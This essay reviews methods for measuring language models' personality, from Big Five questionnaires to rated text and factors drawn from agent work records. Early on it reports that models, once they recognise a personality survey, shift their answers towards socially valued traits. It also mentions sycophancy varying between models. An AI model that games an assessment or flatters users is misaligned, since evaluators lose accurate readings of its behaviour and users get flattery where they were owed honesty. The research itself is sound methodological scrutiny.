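The models in the table are more agreeable and conscientious than the average person, and much less neurotic. To test whether language models, like people, give flattering answers about themselves, Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues varied how many Big Five questions they gave a model. Stanford HAI's *Large language models just want to be liked* reports that after a handful of questions, the models could identify the task as a personality survey, and their answers moved towards what society values.

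The effect was large. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*. For agreeableness, that would be almost 0.9 points on the scale in the table above. The shift was smaller for reverse-scored questions but did not disappear, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't fully explain it.

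A defender of questionnaires could reply that the flattering answers are accurate. Developers train assistants to be considerate and calm, so a high agreeableness score may simply describe the assistant persona. This could explain why a model's scores are high, but not why they rise as the number of questions increases. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't become more agreeable between the first question and the twentieth, so the scores at those two points can't both be right.

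Separate prompts should help here too, since a single statement gives a model less evidence that it is taking a personality test, but they may not be enough. Serapio-García and colleagues asked every question separately, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral still scored higher than the base versions on the desirable traits and lower on neuroticism. Those scores could reflect the assistant persona, a bias towards desirable answers, or both. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need a measure that doesn't rely on the model's description of itself.

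### The language of the test

Scores can also change with the language of the questionnaire. Researchers in China gave the 60-item BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese, and to Le Chat in French as well. They repeated every test 30 times and published the results in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026. According to *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report on the study by PCWPlus, the choice of language alone measurably changed the traits in several models' answers. With 30 repetitions, random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences.

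Other studies differ on how much the language matters. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) reports that extraversion scores averaged 8.2% higher in Russian than in English. On a scale for how far self-worth depends on God's love, scores were 20.2% higher in Arabic. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* found subtle but significant differences in GPT-4o's scores across six languages, although the model came across as emotionally stable and moderately sociable in all of them. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tested newer models and found that switching between English and Chinese could raise one score and lower another in the same model. The shifts were smallest for GPT-5.4 and larger for models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

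UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, a university's account of an earlier study, compares the change in ChatGPT's scores to "cultural frame switching", in which people show somewhat different personalities in different languages. On this view, the change is a finding about the model rather than a fault in the questionnaire. But in the same study, ChatGPT adopted national stereotypes when it talked in English with speakers from different countries. The language may work like a persona prompt, suggesting what sort of person should answer.

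The translations could also be responsible. A statement may be easier to agree with in Chinese than in English, so the scores could differ even if nothing about the model had changed. One way to check is to compare ordinary conversations, which need no translated questionnaire. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English and Japanese dialogues, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge their Big Five traits. The scores were generally similar, with larger differences for a few combinations of personality, role and style. This suggests that language affects questionnaires more than conversation, but the evidence is weak because the studies used different languages and models. Anyone who reports a model's questionnaire score should at least report the language of the test.

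### What consistent answers show

High internal consistency means that a respondent's answers to statements about the same trait fit together. Someone who agrees with "I am the life of the party" will usually also say that they talk to many people at parties. Psychologists take this consistency in people as a sign that one underlying trait influences both answers.

A language model could give the same pattern of answers because it has learned which statements go together. Rotem Monsa and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and the other on an astrology textbook, and gave them to 600 people. As 冯 (2026) reports in *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应*, ChatGPT accurately predicted the average answers and the correlations between questions before anyone had taken the tests. A model with this knowledge can answer consistently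 for an extravert, an introvert or a shy animal-shelter worker without having any of their traits. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, GPT-4 role-played real people, and its answers were more internally consistent than people's. This may mean that the model was answering for a simplified idea of each person.

Answers can also fit together because of a bias that has nothing to do with what the statements mean. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as a sum:

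answer = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + error

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait, *b* is a bias towards high or low numbers, and *k* is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-scored one. On a scale from 1 to 5, a person with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias would give 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A respondent with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of 1 would give 4 to both. If a questionnaire contained only statements like "I worry about things", the two respondents would look the same, and both would seem consistent.

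The equation provides a simple test of whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those who rate ordinary items high should rate reversed ones low, so the correlation between the two averages should be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it should be positive. Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, one item at a time and without biographies, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in models. The models' correlations stayed positive after excluding five models that gave the same number to every item. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

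This is compatible with the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found with the same 300 items, because the two studies compared different things. The IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, so a bias towards high numbers mostly cancels out and can't produce an alpha of 0.97. GPT-4o's answers must have depended on what the statements meant. However, the alpha describes differences between 1,250 characters played by one model, while Meyer and colleagues measured differences between models that weren't playing characters. Instruction-tuned models can consistently tell a shy character from a sociable one and still differ from each other mainly in how they use the scale. Researchers have also had trouble recovering the five human dimensions from models' answers, one of the problems that Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) examine in *Personality Without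 Persons?*.

The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues tested, which were the most capable in their sample. It was no larger than the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Questionnaires may therefore be better for comparing the most capable models than for comparing models in general, but ten models are too few to establish this. Researchers comparing models should at least use a questionnaire with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, and report the average for each kind separately. If a model gives high ratings to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", its neuroticism score is weak evidence of how anxious its writing will sound.

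## The case for reading personality from what a model writes

The most direct way to find out how anxious a model's writing sounds is to read it. Users read a model's text but rarely see it fill in a questionnaire. Someone choosing a model for a helpline wants to know whether its replies will come across as kind, and ratings of those replies measure this more directly than the model's answer to a questionnaire item such as "Sympathize with others' feelings".

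Serapio-García and colleagues define synthetic personality as the traits that people may perceive in a model's output. On that definition, researchers want to measure readers' impressions of the output, and questionnaire scores are useful only if they predict those impressions. Some questionnaire statements also make little sense for a model. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) object to statements such as "I see myself as someone who can be moody" because they think language models can't have the emotions these statements presuppose. A reader can judge that a reply sounds moody without deciding whether the model has moods.

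Text is also plentiful. Suppose ratings of two separate replies by the same model correlate at only 0.2 across a group of models. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, the average rating of 20 replies would have a reliability of 0.83, and a researcher can collect 20 replies in minutes.

Finally, researchers can assess a model's writing without revealing in the prompt that they are testing its personality. GPT-4's questionnaire answers became more flattering as it received more personality questions, but a request to plan a holiday gives no hint of a personality test. Developers may still have trained the model to write pleasantly in every context. If so, users encounter that pleasant style too, and a rating should reflect it.

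Researchers find recognisable differences in such text. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports that psychologists there found characteristic personality traits in texts written by language models. How informative a trait score is depends on how the researcher derives it from the text.

### Counting words

The oldest method is to count words by category with a program such as LIWC. The researcher standardises each category's share of the text against a comparison group, then weights the results and combines them into a trait estimate.

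*Personality Vector* (2025), which studies how to change a model's personality by merging models, used word counts to check the results. The researchers gave each model the prompt "Tell me about yourself in 300 words" and built a set of features for each trait from LIWC's counts. The counts are easy to compare because every model writes on the same topic, but the prompt asks for a self-description. A model that writes "I love helping people" raises its count of positive words with a claim about itself, the kind of evidence the text-based approach was supposed to avoid.

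Here is a small example of the whole calculation, with invented norms and correlations. A user asks two models whether to keep passwords in a spreadsheet. One answers curtly, "No. Anyone who opens the file can read every password. Spreadsheets are not encrypted by default. Use a password manager." The other answers warmly, "Great question, and thanks for checking first! Anyone who opens the file could read your passwords, so I'd happily help you choose a password manager."

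The researcher estimates agreeableness from negations and from a list of warm words that includes "great", "thanks" and "happily". In the comparison group, people's writing contains an average of 4% warm words and 2% negations, each with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. To standardise each percentage in a model's answer, the researcher subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation.

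| | Curt answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warm words | 0 of 20 (0%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Negations | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Warm words, standardised | −2 | 4 |
| Negations, standardised | 4 | −1 |
| Estimated agreeableness, in standard deviations | −0.43 | 0.48 |

The weights behind the last row come from people who supplied both a writing sample and a questionnaire. Suppose that their agreeableness scores correlate at 0.12 with warm words and −0.08 with negations. These are similar in size to the strongest correlations with self-reports in Koutsoumpis and colleagues' meta-analysis. People who use more warm words also use fewer negations (*r* = −0.25), so the two counts partly repeat the same information. Regression allows for the overlap:

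weight for warm words = (0.12 − (−0.08)(−0.25)) / (1 − 0.25²) = 0.107

weight for negations = (−0.08 − (0.12)(−0.25)) / (1 − 0.25²) = −0.053

The estimate for the curt answer is therefore 0.107 × (−2) + (−0.053) × 4 = −0.43. The questionnaire that Maria took has an average of 35 and a standard deviation of 6, so the best guesses would be 32.4 for the curt writer and 37.9 for the warm one. Each guess has a 95% margin of about 12 points either way, because the two counts together correlate at only 0.13 with the questionnaire.

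Short texts also make the estimate sensitive to single word choices. If the curt answer had said "unencrypted" instead of "not encrypted", its score would have risen from −0.43 to −0.30. A researcher can solve this by collecting more text.

The standardised values also depend on the comparison group. If the researcher standardised against other models, and those models averaged 10% warm words, the warm answer's value for warm words would drop from 4 to 1. The researcher can easily replace the human averages with model averages. Replacing the weights is harder, because calculating them requires a trusted agreeableness score for every model in the group, which no one has.

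### Classifiers and judge models

A trained classifier extends the same calculation to many more features. It learns from labelled examples which combinations of features predict a high score, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the categories. Early studies used counts from LIWC and similar word lists as features, as Li and colleagues describe.

A judge model works from the raw text instead. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) applies a typical prompt to the introductions of academic papers. The judge must score each of the Big Five traits from 1.0 to 5.0 using only stylistic markers, such as citation patterns, sentence length and modality (words like "may" and "must"), without mentioning the subject of the text.

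Unlike a word count, a judge can take context into account. In the password example, "great" would count as a warm word even in "Great, another spreadsheet full of passwords", which a judge would probably recognise as sarcasm. But nobody can look up the judge's weights. The judge is banned from mentioning the subject, but the subject could still affect its scores. A researcher could test this by rewriting the same content in several styles, and applying the same style to several subjects, to see which changes move the scores.

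People can also rate the passages. This is slower, but it lets researchers check the judge's ratings against human ones, although the judge may share people's biases.

Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula made an early attempt to score models' text automatically in 2022. According to Zheng and colleagues, Karra's team gave models the Big Five Inventory and classified the replies with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, in this case whether each possible label follows from the reply. Zheng and colleagues later tried a similar rater, with one label written as "The personality of the respondent is Very Open." Their rater considers each label separately, so the order of the labels can't affect the result.

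### Open-ended interviews and LMLPA

Karra and colleagues use a simple form of interview: a model answers questions in its own words, and something else scores the answers. InCharacter (Xintao Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models that play fictional characters. An interviewer turns questionnaire items into open-ended questions, and a judge model converts the answers into scores. Researchers can then compare the scores with how people see the character, a standard that doesn't exist for a model speaking as itself. *Personality Vector* used a similar interview alongside its word counts. A GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the paper compared those scores with human judgments.

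Zheng and colleagues built and tested the most fully documented system of this kind, the Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment (LMLPA). They rewrote the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory as questions about language that begin "To what extent do you". The statement about being "depressed, blue" became a question about generating "text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy". Five people with experience in psychology reviewed the questions. One reviewer replaced a question about contradictory instructions with one about whether the model stays kind when a user is rude.

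The model must answer each question in one sentence that includes "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" and gives a reason. The reason helps show what the frequency word means. When the researchers reversed the order of the five words in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's answer to a question about disrespectful text changed from saying that it never generates such text to saying that it always tries to be respectful. The two answers mean nearly the same thing, but a program that looked only for the frequency word would have given them opposite scores.

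A rater then scores each answer from 1 to 5. To choose the rater, Zheng and colleagues had three human experts and three AI models score GPT-4 Turbo's 44 answers. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.70 to 0.81 for a natural language inference model. This strong agreement shows that the rater can distinguish an answer that describes the model as kind from one that describes its range of ideas as narrow. But because all 44 answers came from one model, the comparison doesn't test whether the rater can distinguish a kind model from a slightly kinder one.

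The researchers also checked whether reversing the options changed the results. They measured consistency with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| What the researchers reversed | Inconsistent results, out of 44 | Weighted kappa (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The scale on the ordinary questionnaire | 16 | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.63) |
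| The frequency words in LMLPA's questions | 7 | 0.73 (0.55 to 0.91) |
| The scale that LMLPA's rater used | 6 | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

Zheng and colleagues compare 0.40 with 0.88 and conclude that their system is much more robust. However, the 0.88 measures how consistently the rater scores answers, while the 0.40 measures how consistently the model answers. A fairer comparison uses 0.73, whose confidence interval overlaps the questionnaire's. Even this comparison may favour LMLPA, because reversing the questionnaire's scale also swapped the meanings of the numbers. Open-ended answers are probably more consistent, but the improvement is smaller than the gap between 0.40 and 0.88.

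For the other reliability tests, the researchers created 250 versions of GPT-4 Turbo by combining 10 short biographies with 25 personality descriptions, such as "Very warm, Very kind, Very cooperative". Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.87 for extraversion to 0.94 for openness. As in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, these figures apply to characters described in prompts, not to the model without an assigned character.

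A principal component analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose scores rise and fall together, found four groups instead of one for each of the five traits. The conscientiousness questions were spread across groups that mainly reflected openness, neuroticism and agreeableness. Zheng and colleagues suggest that several traits may show up in the same features of language. If so, a separate conscientiousness score from LMLPA adds little information to the other scores.

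They also tested whether LMLPA could detect personalities that they had assigned to GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Scores generally moved in the requested direction but fell short of the requested level. Models told to be extremely disagreeable should have scored 1 but mostly scored 2 or 3. At the highest requested level of neuroticism, Llama 3's score fell to around 2. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that stop models from expressing extreme traits. That is plausible, but a rater that avoids extreme scores could produce some of the same pattern.

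A more basic problem with using LMLPA as evidence for the text-based approach is that the model's answers are still self-reports. In one answer that the raters scored, the model wrote that it often shows a limited range on creative topics because it feels "more comfortable sticking to what I know". This claim lowers its openness score, whatever its creative writing is like. The prompt also begins "You are about to participate in a personality test", so LMLPA loses the advantage of assessing a model without its knowledge.

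A better interview would put the model in a situation instead of asking about it. To find out whether a model is kind to rude users, the researcher could send it a rude message and rate the reply. Li and colleagues describe PsychoGAT, a similar method for people, which turns questionnaire items into interactive stories and infers traits from the choices people make in them.

### What counts as a sign of a trait

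Any scorer, whether a word counter, a judge or a person, has to treat some features of the text as signs of particular traits. Some of these links have much stronger support than others.

| Feature of the text | Trait it is supposed to indicate | Support for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion words | High extraversion and agreeableness | Small correlations in people |
| Negative emotion words | High neuroticism | Small correlations in people |
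| Confident, assertive wording | High extraversion | Some research on people |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | High openness | Some research on people |
| Use of evidence, orderly reasoning | High conscientiousness | Mostly the definition of the trait |
| Conceding a point | High agreeableness | Mostly the definition of the trait |
| Readiness to disagree | Low agreeableness | Mostly the definition of the trait, which is ambiguous here |
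| Consistent answers | High conscientiousness | Mostly the definition of the trait |

Tone has the best support. For example, Mairesse and colleagues linked negative emotion words to low emotional stability. But Zheng and colleagues cite research that links the same words to lower conscientiousness and extraversion as well as higher neuroticism, so a gloomy passage could change three scores at once.

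The evidence for argumentation style is weaker and sometimes contradictory. Zheng and colleagues associate frequent negations and tentative words with high conscientiousness, citing Pennebaker and King's study of student essays. Mairesse and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that conscientious people avoid negations. Whether a tool counted negations as evidence for or against conscientiousness would therefore depend on which summary its builder used.

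Disagreement is ambiguous for a different reason. In the version of the Big Five that Zheng and colleagues use, agreeableness includes both compliance and straightforwardness. If a model corrects a user who says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it is being straightforward but not compliant, so the reply is evidence for both high and low agreeableness. The tone of the correction matters too. "Wrong, it's far too narrow" and "Lots of people believe that, but it's too narrow to see" contain the same correction, but only the second includes a concession. A researcher will learn more by scoring readiness to disagree and tone separately than by combining them into one number.

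Differences in how much models hedge are only informative if the models answer the same questions. Writing "probably" about next month's weather may just be accurate, but writing it about the boiling point of water at sea level is unusually tentative. Researchers can therefore give every model the same mix of settled and uncertain questions.

A trait score only makes sense if the model is somewhat consistent, because a model that is warm in half of its replies and cold in the rest has no single level of warmth to report. Researchers can also treat consistency as a sign of conscientiousness, as LMLPA does with a question about illogical answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's answers before and after they reversed the frequency words had a median similarity above 0.96, where 1 means identical. But they had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to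 zero. Very similar answers are expected at that setting, so they aren't evidence that the model is conscientious.

### Scoring style without the Big Five

Some researchers report only the style, because inferring the Big Five traits from it is the weakest step in the calculation.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit that uses an AI annotator to compare pairs of replies to the same prompt on a list of traits. If one model's reply were more polite in 70 of 100 pairs, a researcher could report that result without deciding how politeness relates to agreeableness. Because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, differences in what users asked can't explain the result. The toolkit also works on datasets of human feedback, where people have chosen the reply they prefer, so it can help show which styles people reward. The researchers published the annotations, so others can check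 them.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a larger public comparison, AA-PersonalityBench, in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, it measures how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. A judge scores 30 traits, which the firm combines into 8 indexes, and the benchmark also measures 21 characteristics of communication. Reporting both is useful because one can help explain the other. For example, if the models with the highest warmth scores also wrote the longest replies, a reader could ask whether the judge was rewarding length.

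Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, scored 144 traits with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the results of pairwise contests into a ranking. All the models they tested tended to express systematic, methodical and analytical traits, and to suppress traits such as remorse and sycophancy. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) puts more emphasis on differences between models. A judge model scored 18 models against detailed rubrics and described their communication style with a version of the Myers-Briggs types. The models' core reasoning abilities were similar, but traits such as sycophancy varied.

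Both findings can be right. Sycophancy could rank near the bottom of the 144 traits in every model and still be twice as common in one model as in another. A ranking helps describe what models have in common, but a buyer choosing between two models needs to know how much of a trait each one shows.

Dropping the Big Five doesn't help much if the model is still describing itself. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about how models behave and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five dimensions that suit a chatbot better than the human ones do: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Scores on these dimensions still failed to predict behaviour. Researchers can measure verbosity directly by counting the words in a model's replies.

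## The case for deriving traits from records of agents at work

Even researchers who score only a model's text usually decide beforehand which traits to look for. Zhao and colleagues instead collected records of agents carrying out tasks and searched them for habits that distinguish one model from another. They grouped the habits that tend to occur together and then gave the groups names such as "planful" and "energetic".

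The Big Five summarise how people differ from one another, but models may differ in other ways, which traits derived from work records could capture. Work tasks, like other ordinary writing tasks, give a model no hint that its personality is being tested. The records also show the model's actions as well as its wording, including whether it checks its work, which someone who hands over a long job will notice.

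Zhao and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe their records as "in the wild". The records come from 21 benchmarks, so most of the agents were taking tests of ability rather than working for customers.

### From work records to features

The researchers started with 345,667 runs, each the record of one agent attempting one task. They removed runs by models outside the group they wanted to study, along with runs that were very short, incomplete or split between several agents. They also dropped models that had worked on only one of the 12 task types, because a trait has to recur across situations. Finally, they kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses.

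Just over half of those runs come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a command line. Its tasks fall under several of the 12 types, including science, security and software engineering. Two types of task can therefore share a benchmark and much the same way of working, which makes it easier for a habit to look general.

Each run yielded 211 features of action and 107 of language. For the action features, a judge model (GPT-OSS-120B) read every step, picked out up to three short quotations from each, and labelled each quotation with one of ten kinds of action. The labels come from the taxonomy in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which was built from researchers' descriptions of their own agents. For example, "planning" means deciding what to do next, and "reasoning" means working on information that the agent already has. The features record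 how often each action occurs, which actions occur in the same step, which actions follow which, and whether they come early or late in the run.

To measure the language features, the researchers deleted code, file paths and terminal output, then ran LIWC on the remaining prose. That prose includes the agent's messages to the user and any recorded reasoning.

They then corrected each feature for its setting, using the sum of task, harness and model effects described earlier:

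adjusted value = measured value − (task effect + harness effect) + average of those effects over all runs

Suppose "we" makes up 3% of a model's words in one run. If the task and harness together add 1.5 percentage points in that run, compared with 0.5 points in the average run, the adjusted value is 3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2%. The equation needs a separate term for the model because some harnesses run mostly one model. Without that term, the equation would attribute the model's own habits to the harness, and the correction would remove them.

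### The three filters

A feature had to pass three tests to count as part of a trait. The first was split-half reliability. For each model and type of task, the researchers divided the runs randomly into two halves and averaged the feature in each. They then correlated the two sets of averages. Half the runs give a noisier average than all of them, so the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full set from the correlation *r* between halves:

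reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

A correlation of 0.60 gives 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75, which passes the threshold of 0.70. A correlation of 0.50 gives 0.67, which fails.

The second filter was consistency across tasks. For every pair of task types, the researchers correlated the models' averages on one with their averages on the other. The mean of these correlations had to be at least 0.30, a threshold the researchers chose because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed it.

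The third was the share of variance due to the model, known as the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between runs of the same model)

The threshold was 0.10. Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first filter, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. Those 79 included 31 action features and 48 language features.

The second threshold is low. With a correlation of 0.30, a model that is above average on one type of task has only a 60% chance of being above average on another. The surviving features had a higher median cross-task correlation of 0.49, which raises that chance to 66%, and the correlation for "we" was 0.71. But some of the correlations may be very noisy, because the researchers accepted any pair of task types with at least four models in common.

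With an ICC of 0.10, 90% of the remaining variation lies between runs of the same model, but averages over many runs can still be reliable. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, with runs in place of questionnaire items, an average of 10 runs has a reliability of 0.53 and an average of 100 has 0.92. Zhao and colleagues had about 350 runs per model, enough to compare the models' averages. A user who watches one run, however, will mostly see the effects of things other than the model. Even for "we", which had the highest ICC, the model accounted for only 49% of the variance.

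### Factor analysis and the six factors

Many of the 79 features overlap. If models that write "please" more often also write "we" and "thanks" more often, one number can stand for all three. Factor analysis finds such groups of features and attributes each one to a single underlying dimension, called a factor. A feature's loading is the strength of its link with a factor, which here ranges from −1 to 1.

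The method assumes that two features correlate only because they share factors, so the products of their loadings on each factor should add up to their correlation. Polite words and words about helping have loadings of 0.83 and 0.80 on one of the language factors. That factor alone implies a correlation of 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.66, and the other three language factors raise it to 0.73.

The researchers analysed actions and language separately. They kept a factor only if it explained more variance than the corresponding factor usually does in random data of the same size. Two factors explained 78% of the variance in the action features, and four explained 71% of the variance in the language features. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average model.

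| Factor | High scorers | Low scorers | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | State the next step almost every time | Act without a stated plan, or plan once at the start | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.98), Kimi K3 (1.72) | GPT-5.1 (−2.65), o4-mini (−1.75) |
| Deliberate | Analyse each result before acting | Go from one tool call to the next with little analysis | Kimi K2.7 Code (3.22), Llama 3.1 70B (3.13) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (−1.53), GPT-5 nano (−1.51) |
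| Talkative | Write full sentences with many pronouns and articles | Write terse notes with numbers and long technical words | GPT-4o (3.17), Llama 3.1 405B (2.87) | GPT-5 Codex (−1.86), GPT-5.1 Codex (−1.50) |
| Responsible | Use "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Use "I" and words of certainty such as "actually" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (4.33), GPT-4o (3.23) | Qwen3.6 27B (−1.54), Qwen3.7 Plus (−1.48) |
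| Energetic | Narrate their own checking: "let me check", "Great, I can see" | Write flat, qualified description | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp (1.92), MiniMax M2.1 (1.66) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−2.22), Kimi K3 (−1.97) |
| Absolutist | Use "not", "never", "all" and "always" | Use few such words | Gemini 3 Pro (4.18), DeepSeek V3.2 (3.49) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−1.85), MiniMax M2.1 (−1.50) |

To check that no single type of task had produced these factors, the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one type each time. Both action factors reappeared every time with almost the same loadings. The language factors were less stable. The analysis produced four of them in only six repeats, and Absolutist disappeared without the dialogue tasks. Leaving out Terminal-Bench would be a harder test, since its runs are spread over several types and most of those runs stayed in the data each time.

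The stability of the action factors is also less impressive than it looks, because many of their features measure nearly the same thing. Of the 31 action features, 20 measure planning or reasoning in some form. They include the share of labels that are planning, the same share in the early, middle and late parts of the run, and the chances that planning follows evaluation, reflection or a decision. A model that plans in nearly every step will score high on all of these. A planning factor therefore shows that models differ in how much they plan, but not that planning belongs to a broader disposition.

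The language features have the same problem. LIWC counts "we" as a pronoun, a function word and a word about belonging to a group, so one word can raise several features.

### Whether the labels and scores describe the model

The action factors also depend on the judge model's labels, which agreed poorly with a human annotator's. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on 56 steps from eight runs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the actions behind the two factors. The judge found planning in 22 steps and the annotator found it in 11. For reasoning, the counts were 18 and eight.

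The taxonomy may not be the problem. When two people labelled the same 90 quotations for Gao and colleagues, their agreement on the ten main actions was 0.81. Their task was easier, though, because the quotations had already been selected, whereas the judge and the human in the other study each chose their own. The ranking of models would be unaffected if the judge exaggerates planning equally for every model, but it would be wrong if the judge is more likely to detect planning in one model's phrasing than in another's. The high split-half reliabilities wouldn't reveal that bias, since it would affect both halves.

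Missing text could distort the scores too. Almost every OpenAI model scores below average on Planful. OpenAI generally withholds its reasoning models' full reasoning from outside developers, so any plans the models made there would be missing from public records. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, which doesn't produce separate reasoning, also scores below average, at −1.10. Researchers could check how much the missing text matters by scoring only the messages that every model makes visible.

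Independent evidence supports the broader claim that models have recognisable working habits. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs on programming tasks. They described each of 111 combinations of model, harness and settings by eight features, such as the share of actions spent reading files and whether the agent stopped without a passing test. They then tried to recognise each combination from its runs on a different set of software projects. The closest profile was the right one 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. The figure was 85.5% among the 107 combinations that used the same general-purpose harness, so differences between harnesses can't explain most of the success. The researchers acknowledge that the combinations attempted different tasks, which might have made them easier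 to recognise.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) also found that, within each of two harnesses, models differed in the order of their actions, whether they checked their edits and where they put explanations.

But a profile can be recognisable without describing a disposition of the model. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in one harness at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons about a problem. The agent reviewed its changes after the final edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest level and 66.8% at the highest level tested. The weights were the same, yet a user would probably call the agent far more careful at the highest level. Zhao and colleagues' equation has no term for reasoning effort, so if people usually run one model at high effort and another at low effort, the difference will look like a trait.

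Ability can also look like a trait. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) sorted 126 agent configurations into five types of run and found that one harness produced short, simple runs with weak models and longer, more deliberate ones with strong models. A weak model's run may be short because the model can't generate other approaches.

### What the names add

Naming factors after the analysis prevents researchers from finding only the traits they expected, but the names can still overstate what the factors measure. "Responsible" usually suggests that an agent keeps its commitments and admits mistakes. The strongest features of the factor with that name are words about other people, polite words, "we", and LIWC's score for confident, high-status language, so "collegial wording" would be a more accurate name. An agent would raise its score by writing "We have now fixed the problem, thanks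 for your patience", even if it had not run a test.

"Talkative" is also misleading, since the factor measures sentence form rather than the length of the text. Two full sentences could score higher than ten pages of clipped notes. The strongest feature of "Absolutist" is negation, which an agent needs to report that a file does not exist or that a test found no errors, so a high score need not reflect the rigid outlook the name suggests.

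The names matter because Zhao and colleagues use them to decide which questionnaire trait each one should match. They pair Responsible with agreeableness, Energetic with extraversion, and both Planful and Deliberate with conscientiousness. A pair may fail to correlate because the model describes itself inaccurately or because the two scores measure different traits. Campbell and Fiske's test for convergent validity applies only when both scores measure the same trait.

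### Correlations with Big Five questionnaires

None of the matched pairs had a statistically significant correlation. Across all 30 combinations of a factor and a Big Five trait, correlations averaged 0.11 in size. Three unmatched combinations had p-values below 0.05, but chance alone would produce one or two among 30. Zhao and colleagues conclude that what a model reports about its personality is largely unrelated to its behaviour, and contrast their results with correlations of around 0.30 in people.

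The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for some pairs than for others. The reported p-values imply that about 65 models had both kinds of score. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation *r*, statisticians convert it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. For Energetic and extraversion, *r* is 0.07, so *z* is also 0.07, with a standard error of 1/√62 = 0.127. The interval for *z* runs from −0.18 to 0.32, and converting its ends back to correlations gives the last row below.

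| Matched pair | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planful and conscientiousness | 0.12 | −0.13 to 0.35 |
| Responsible and agreeableness | −0.20 | −0.42 to 0.05 |
| Energetic and extraversion | 0.07 | −0.18 to 0.31 |

Only the agreeableness result rules out a correlation of 0.30. For the other two pairs, the data are compatible with both no relation and a relation as strong as the one found in humans.

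The human figure is also a demanding standard for the language factors. In Koutsoumpis and colleagues' meta-analysis, no single category of words had a correlation above 0.14 with people's self-reports, so a correlation of 0.07 between energetic wording and extraversion is not far from what the same kind of evidence shows in people.

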